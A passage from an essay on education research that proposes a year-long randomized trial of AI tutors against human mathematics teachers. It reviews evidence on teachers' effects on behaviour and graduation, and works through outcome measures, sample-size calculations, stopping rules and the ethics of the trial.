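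None of this shows that Alpha's method fails, and its pupils may well learn faster because they work at their own level or because somebody notices every day whether they have finished. But the guides may deserve as much of the credit as the software, and the school's results can't separate their effects. In January 2025, Pennsylvania's education department rejected an application for an online charter school based on the same model, partly because it considered the model untested. Arizona had approved one the month before. Charter schools are publicly funded and usually admit pupils by lottery when they have too many applicants, so the applicants who lose a popular school's lottery could provide the comparison group that Alpha's private schools lack.

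## What would have to be measured before lessons are automated

Trials that compare AI tutors with other kinds of teaching have mostly been too short to show what a year without a teacher would do. In a November 2026 review from Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 studies strong enough to show that generative AI had caused a change in teaching or learning, up from 20 in their review that March. Most of the new ones involved students past school age. In the American studies where AI's benefits still showed on a later test, that test came three days to a week afterwards. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether the gains last longer. They also found little evidence of how routine use of AI in lessons affects pupils socially or emotionally.

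A Turkish trial in their review suggests that average test scores alone can miss harm to pupils. Sungu and colleagues gave some secondary teachers a general AI assistant. The teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Test scores didn't change reliably overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been weaker before the trial. Pupils also became less motivated and perhaps less confident. Nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI, so disclosure can't explain the drop, though some may have guessed.

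### What teachers change besides test scores

Economists estimate a teacher's "value-added" by checking whether her pupils do better than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, applied the method to behaviour as well as test scores. He used records on about 574,000 ninth-graders (aged about 14) in North Carolina and combined their absences, suspensions, grades and progress to the next year into a single index. In an earlier draft, Jackson (2016) gave these weights:

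index = 0.64 × grades + 0.57 × moved up on time − 0.45 × absences − 0.35 × suspended

He then followed the pupils to the end of high school. *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, his summary of the results in Education Next, reports how much a pupil's chance of graduating on time changes when each measure rises by one standard deviation, roughly from average to the 85th percentile.

| Measure in ninth grade | Change in chance of graduating on time |
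|---|---|
| Pupil's own test scores | +1.9 points |
| Pupil's own behaviour index | +15.8 points |
| Teacher's effect on test scores | +0.12 points |
| Teacher's effect on the behaviour index | +1.46 points |

The last figure is small, about one or two extra graduates per hundred pupils, but it is the effect of one teacher in one year, and pupils have many teachers. Its exact size is uncertain, because the 2016 draft put it at 0.78 points with a slightly different sample. In both versions, a teacher's effect on behaviour predicted graduation far better than her effect on test scores did.

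A teacher's effect on behaviour also has little to do with their effect on test scores. Among the third of teachers who did worst on behaviour, nearly 40 percent were above average at raising test scores. Similarly, Gershenson (2016), in *Linking Teacher Quality, Student*, found that primary teachers in North Carolina affected pupils' attendance, but those who raised test scores didn't necessarily improve it. *The Effects of Teacher Quality* links the state's school and court records and finds that teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also made later arrests less likely, while a teacher's effect on test scores was unrelated to arrests.

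These studies all compare teachers with one another, not with machines. A patient AI tutor might even improve attendance among pupils who dread being embarrassed in class. But the studies do show that good test results are not a safe guide to attendance or graduation. Suppose an AI tutor matches the average teacher on test scores but affects behaviour only as well as a teacher one standard deviation below average. By Jackson's published figures, about 15 fewer pupils in every 1,000 would graduate on time, with no difference in test scores.

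The evidence on relationships points the same way, though less firmly. Roorda, Koomen and colleagues (2011) pooled 99 studies in *The Influence of Affective Teacher–Student Relationships on Students' School Engagement and Achievement*. Warm teacher–pupil relationships had a correlation of 0.34 with pupils' engagement in school and 0.16 with their achievement, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with achievement was 0.24 when researchers measured it by grades, but only 0.07 when they used test scores. A correlation of 0.07 would account for about half of one percent of the differences between pupils' scores.

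Grades may reward effort that tests don't pick up, or teachers may mark more generously when they like a pupil. Some of the link between engagement and the teacher-pupil relationship comes from asking the same person about both, since it fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when different people reported on each. Engagement may also produce the warm relationship, because keen pupils are easier to get on with.

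A more recent review, *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues, 2025), complicates the contrast between engagement and achievement. It combined 26 meta-analyses covering about 2.64 million pupils and found that teacher-student relationships had links of similar size with achievement, motivation, belonging, well-being and four other groups of outcomes. *Affective Teacher–Student Relationships and Students' Engagement and Achievement* (2017), a 189-study update to Roorda's work, suggests that relationships affect achievement partly through engagement. If so, a class that lost its teacher might become less engaged months before its scores fell, and a short trial would miss the fall in scores.

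### Nine outcomes and an instrument for each

School records cover only part of what could go wrong. Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce* notes that these records are imprecise and don't capture a pupil's sense of belonging, so researchers would also need questionnaires and observation.

| Outcome | Instrument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that lasts | Standardised test without the software at the end of the year and 12 months later | Some pupils will have moved away |
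| Transfer | Unfamiliar problems by authors who haven't seen the software's exercises | Harder to mark consistently |
| Attendance and persistence | Registers, suspensions and progress to the next year | Schools record misconduct differently |
| Belonging and relatedness | Pupils' ratings of whether adults at school understand and care about them | Polite answers |
| Help-seeking | Observers record what pupils do when a task is too hard | Pupils behave differently when watched |
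| Attachment to the agent | Questions after a planned week without it | Some pupils will just miss the screen |
| Trust when it errs | Pupils accept or reject a mixture of right and wrong answers | An artificial task |
| Safeguarding | The school's log of concerns, set against a survey of pupils | Serious cases are rare |
| Gaps between groups | All of the above by starting score, special needs and family income | Some groups are small |

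Testing pupils without the software is the easiest measurement to get right, and it can change the result. In one experiment that Walker and colleagues describe, university teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Their students' revised work earned higher marks, but the students did no better on a later test.

Comparing grades takes more care than Jackson's index suggests. Teachers give all the marks in an ordinary school, but if an agent marks its own class, higher grades could just mean that the agent is lenient. The same outside markers should grade some work from every class, without knowing which class it came from. The rest of the index uses records that schools already keep, although Jackson warns that teachers could improve their results on the index without helping anyone, by inflating grades or leaving misconduct unrecorded.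 The temptation would be stronger for a school or company that wanted the trial to succeed.

Researchers often measure relationships with the Student-Teacher Relationship Scale, on which a teacher rates her closeness, conflict and dependency with each pupil. The scale has its own meta-analysis, *Meta-Analytic Associations Between the Student-Teacher Relationship Scale and Students’ Social Competence* (2024). But an AI tutor can't sensibly fill it in, and a supervising adult who sees the class for one subject may not know the pupils well enough. Pupils would therefore have to rate the relationships themselves, using statements like those in the California tutoring study. They should rate the adults at school separately from the agent. Otherwise, a child who feels that the tutor cares about her and that no adult does would look the same in the results as one who feels cared for by a teacher.

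A pupil who asks fewer questions may have become more independent or may have given up. To help tell which, an observer could give the class a task that most pupils can't finish, then note how long each one tries, whom or what they ask, and whether they return to it afterwards.

As an example of attachment, Qadir and Mumtaz mention that users in safety tests of GPT-4o said things like "This is our last day together". After a planned week without the agent, researchers could ask pupils whether they missed it, what they missed, and whether they had told it anything they hadn't told a person. Some attachment may be harmless, but it would be more worrying if the children who missed the agent most were also spending less time with friends than in the autumn. The same questionnaire could ask about this.

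Pupils can trust an agent too much or too little. Qadir and Mumtaz describe an experiment in which people with a very reliable automated aid did worse than people with none. They missed 55 percent of the events that the aid failed to flag and followed nearly all of its wrong instructions. Other people lose confidence in a program faster than they would in a person who made the same mistake. A usable score has to penalise both:

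trust score = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A pupil's score is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. A pupil who accepts nine of ten right answers and two of ten wrong ones scores 0.7, while one who accepts or rejects everything scores 0. Researchers should run this as a separate exercise, tell pupils beforehand that some answers will be wrong, and correct every error before the pupils leave. Planting errors in real lessons would be more realistic, but some pupils would probably go on believing them.

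Counting safeguarding concerns can mislead in the same way as counting questions. If the agent's classes produce half as many reports of bullying or trouble at home, the children may be safer, or the adults may be missing more. A survey can separate these by asking every pupil whether something had worried them that year and whether an adult at school knew:

share noticed = pupils whose worry an adult knew about / pupils who reported a worry

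Researchers can't promise pupils complete secrecy in the survey, because they have to act if they learn that a child is in danger. Pupils should know this before they answer.

### One trial in full

A trial using all nine measures might automate mathematics lessons in the first year of secondary school. Pupils of that age usually have a different teacher for each subject, so they would still have their other teachers. For the same reason, the trial couldn't show what would happen to six-year-olds who spend the whole day with one teacher.

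Each school would enter three classes, or a multiple of three, and a computer would randomly assign each class to one of three groups. Classes in the first group would have their usual teacher. In the second, the teacher would also use an AI agent in about half the lessons, as teachers did with Gemini in Sierra Leone. In the third, the agent would teach while an adult started the sessions, kept order, encouraged pupils and reported concerns, but didn't teach mathematics. The adult's duties need to be spelled out because the Stanford tutors and Alpha's guides did very different amounts of work, though both were "adults in the room".

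Comparing pupils taught by a teacher alone with pupils taught by an agent alone would test whether the agent can replace the teacher. The study would also need a class with both, because pupils might do as well with the agent alone as with a teacher alone, but much better with both. In that case, a school that replaced the teacher would give up the larger gain.

Randomizing within schools can blur the comparison, because pupils can ask a friend's teacher for help and teachers can borrow ideas from the class next door. Assigning whole schools would avoid this but make the trial far less precise. *Improving the Design of Evaluations that Include Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Mulolli, Hedberg and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with 40 schools, four teachers in each and 25 pupils per teacher. The smallest effect researchers could detect would be 0.107 SD if they randomized teachers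 within schools and 0.210 SD if they randomized schools.

The trial would run for a full school year, long enough for much of the novelty effect to wear off. The following year, every class would go back to an ordinary teacher. Pupils would take tests without the software in June, in September and again the next June. An outside organisation would write and mark the tests without knowing which group each pupil was in, and the researchers would publish their plan before the first lesson.

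Researchers would also log every session and every minute of use, since pupils have often barely used the AI tutors that schools gave them. A class that gave up on the agent in November would still count as part of the agent group. Schools that bought the software would run the same risk of classes giving up on it, and leaving those classes out of the analysis would hide that risk.

Models improve within months, so the software would probably be out of date by the final test. The researchers could let the company update it during the year and record each version, and the trial would then evaluate whichever version schools had at the time. A much better model might make the mathematics results obsolete. Those on attendance, belonging and safeguarding would probably stay relevant for longer, because they depend more on whether a teacher is there.

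### Asking about detection without planting the idea

Pupils taught by an agent would know it is a machine, and in the EU the law would require someone to tell them. It is still unclear whether pupils would notice that an AI model had drafted the written comments on their homework if a person approved every comment first. To test this, a teacher could write the comments in some weeks of the year and check an AI model's drafts in others.

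Before the trial, every family would get the same letter explaining that people will write some of the year's homework comments and AI will draft others, that a teacher will read them all, and that pupils will learn at the end which were which. Parents would give consent, and pupils would separately say whether they agreed. The letter would make pupils more alert to AI comments than an ordinary class would be, so the trial would probably overstate how many would notice without it. Georgia Tech avoided this problem in its first term by telling students nothing, which is much harder to justify with 11-year-olds.

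Researchers can limit further prompting by asking questions in a fixed order, with no way to go back:

1. What were the comments on your homework like this term? Did anything about them surprise you?
2. Who do you think wrote them? (Pupils answer in their own words, and "I haven't thought about it" is a valid answer.)
3. For each of these ten comments, do you think a person or an AI wrote it, and how sure are you?

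The first question identifies pupils who raise the idea themselves. The last gives the rates of correct detections and false alarms needed to calculate d′, provided that the ten comments include some from each source and the pupils don't know how many.

The questions could make pupils suspicious for the rest of the year. To measure this, the researchers would ask a random half of the pupils in January and everyone in June. If the pupils asked in January were much more likely to mention AI unprompted in June, the earlier questions had probably given them the idea. Afterwards, each pupil would be told who had written the comments they received and could withdraw their answers from the study.

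### How many classes

A trial needs enough pupils to separate a real difference from luck. For two equal groups, the number in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding an effect of that size if it exists. To detect 0.2 SD, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 pupils in each group.

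That would be enough if the researchers assigned pupils one by one. But pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and one another, so their scores tend to be alike and each extra classmate adds less information than a pupil from elsewhere. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and classes have 25 pupils, the required number grows by the "design effect":

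1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

The trial then needs 392 × 4.6, or about 1,800 pupils in each group, which is 73 classes.

The 0.15 is an assumption, and the number of classes needed depends heavily on it. Mulolli and colleagues found that the share of score variation between teachers in the same school ranged from about 0.03 to 0.40 in tests from four American states in grades 3 to 8. The trial would need 27 classes in each group at 0.03 and 167 at 0.40. English researchers can find figures for their own schools in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Improving power calculations in educational trials*.

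Seventy-three classes are enough to detect a fairly large difference, but not to show that an agent is as good as a teacher. Even if the two groups scored exactly the same, the margin of error would be about 0.14 SD either way. To support replacing teachers, researchers would need a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether any loss is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of 0.1 SD and an agent that is really just as good, the formula gives 1,568 independent pupils in each group, or 289 classes after applying the design effect.

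Even 0.1 SD is a generous limit. It is more than Tennessee's pupils gained from a year of Khan Academy, so an agent could pass while reducing pupils' learning by more than that program increased it. Halving the limit to 0.05 SD would quadruple the number of classes needed.

A baseline test makes the trial much cheaper. Much of the difference between classes in June already exists in September, and a test at the start lets researchers subtract it. If the baseline explains a share B of the variation between classes and a share P of the variation between pupils within a class, the number of classes in each group is

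k = 2 × 7.84 / d² × [0.15 × (1 − B) + 0.85 × (1 − P) / 25]

In Mulolli and colleagues' data, the previous year's scores explained about 73 to 99 percent of the variation between teachers and 43 to 68 percent of the variation between pupils. The table uses the lowest figure in each range.

| Classes of 25 in each group | To detect a difference of 0.2 SD | To show the agent is at most 0.1 SD worse |
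|---|---|---|
| Without a baseline test | 73 | 289 |
| With a baseline test | 24 | 94 |

Three groups of 94 classes would contain about 7,000 pupils, or about 8,500 with a fifth more added in case schools drop out. A trial of this size is large but feasible, since Li and colleagues followed 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters, and Eedi's current trial covers about 15,000 pupils. The researchers should also state in advance that the main comparison is between teacher and agent. Treating all three comparisons as equally important would require a stricter significance threshold and about a third more classes.

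The baseline test helps much less with the other outcomes, because last year's mathematics score is a poor predictor of whether a child feels that anyone cares about her. Without a useful baseline, a trial with 94 classes in each group could detect a difference of about 0.18 SD on a questionnaire.

Rare events are even harder to measure. Suppose serious safeguarding concerns are raised about 2 percent of pupils a year in classes taught by teachers, or 47 pupils in 94 classes. The trial would have a good chance of detecting a change only if concerns were raised about roughly half as many pupils in the agent's classes. A smaller fall could matter a great deal to the children affected but be impossible to tell from chance, so someone would have to examine individual cases as well as count them.

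Spybrook, Kelcey and Dong point out that detecting effects that differ between pupils needs its own power calculation. The result is fairly encouraging for this design because most classes contain both stronger and weaker pupils, so differences between classes largely cancel out when researchers compare the two groups. With the same baseline test, the trial could detect a change of about 0.11 SD in the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of each class. For a group that makes up one pupil in ten, such as children in special education, it could detect a change of about 0.19 SD in the gap between them and their classmates. Both figures assume that the agent changes the gap by about the same amount in every class.

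### When to stop

A board with no ties to the company or the researchers would see the results as they came in and could end the trial. Its rules should be in place before the first lesson, because a board will find it easier to excuse results it has already seen.

Some events should shut the agent off at once in every class, whatever the test scores. For example, if a child told the agent about abuse and no adult was told, the agent would stay off until someone had found and fixed the cause. The board would review absences and safeguarding reports every half-term.

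The rule for stopping the trial if pupils fall behind should be stricter than the usual significance threshold, because checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A common choice is to stop at the halfway point only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. With 94 classes in each group and a baseline test, that means stopping if the agent's pupils are about 0.12 SD behind in January.

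The board shouldn't stop the trial early if the agent is doing well, even in a district that is short of teachers. Good scores in January wouldn't show whether pupils will remember the mathematics a year later or have stopped asking adults for help.

Individual classes also need protection. If a class missed more than half its sessions for three weeks, it would get a teacher, though its results would still count in the agent's group. Any pupil who had fallen behind by June would be entitled to extra teaching, starting after the September test. The final test would therefore measure any loss that remained after the extra teaching. Withholding those lessons for another year would make a cleaner experiment, but no school should agree to that.

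### Children as subjects

The trial would take a mathematics teacher away from some children by lottery. The children are too young to consent for themselves, and they could not get the year back if the agent failed. Some parents would consent because they didn't want to annoy the school. Medical researchers justify randomizing patients by equipoise, which means that experts don't know which treatment is better. Equipoise is doubtful for pupils who struggle, because the children who most needed practice in the Stanford trials were the least likely to use the software.

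Supporters of a trial can reply that schools are already experimenting on children. Salamanca, for example, planned to give Optio to 500 students within months. Such a purchase has no comparison group, no outside board and often no consent. It can also look successful when it isn't, because practice scores can rise while pupils learn less, as happened in Turkey with unrestricted GPT-4. Qadir and Mumtaz argue that institutions are deploying these systems faster than researchers can evaluate them.

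The reply is good where a school would otherwise adopt the agent anyway. It doesn't justify a lottery that takes teachers from children whose school had no such plan, even if schools elsewhere are careless. In some places the law may settle the matter first. Assemblywoman Tapia's bill in New York, as introduced, would forbid the trial group in which the agent teaches with only a supervising adult present.

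Running the trial in stages could answer much of the objection. In the first year, schools would compare only teachers who use the agent with teachers who do not, so no child would lose a teacher. Researchers would then try the agent with a supervising adult for one unit of a few weeks, and extend the trial to a year only if the board found no harm.

The year-long trial could also be limited to schools that can't fill their mathematics posts. Some classes there will lack a qualified teacher with or without the trial, and choosing them by lottery is fairer than leaving the choice to the timetable. Finding enough of these schools would take longer. Their teachers may also be less experienced or have too many classes, so a fully staffed district couldn't use a good result there to justify cutting posts.
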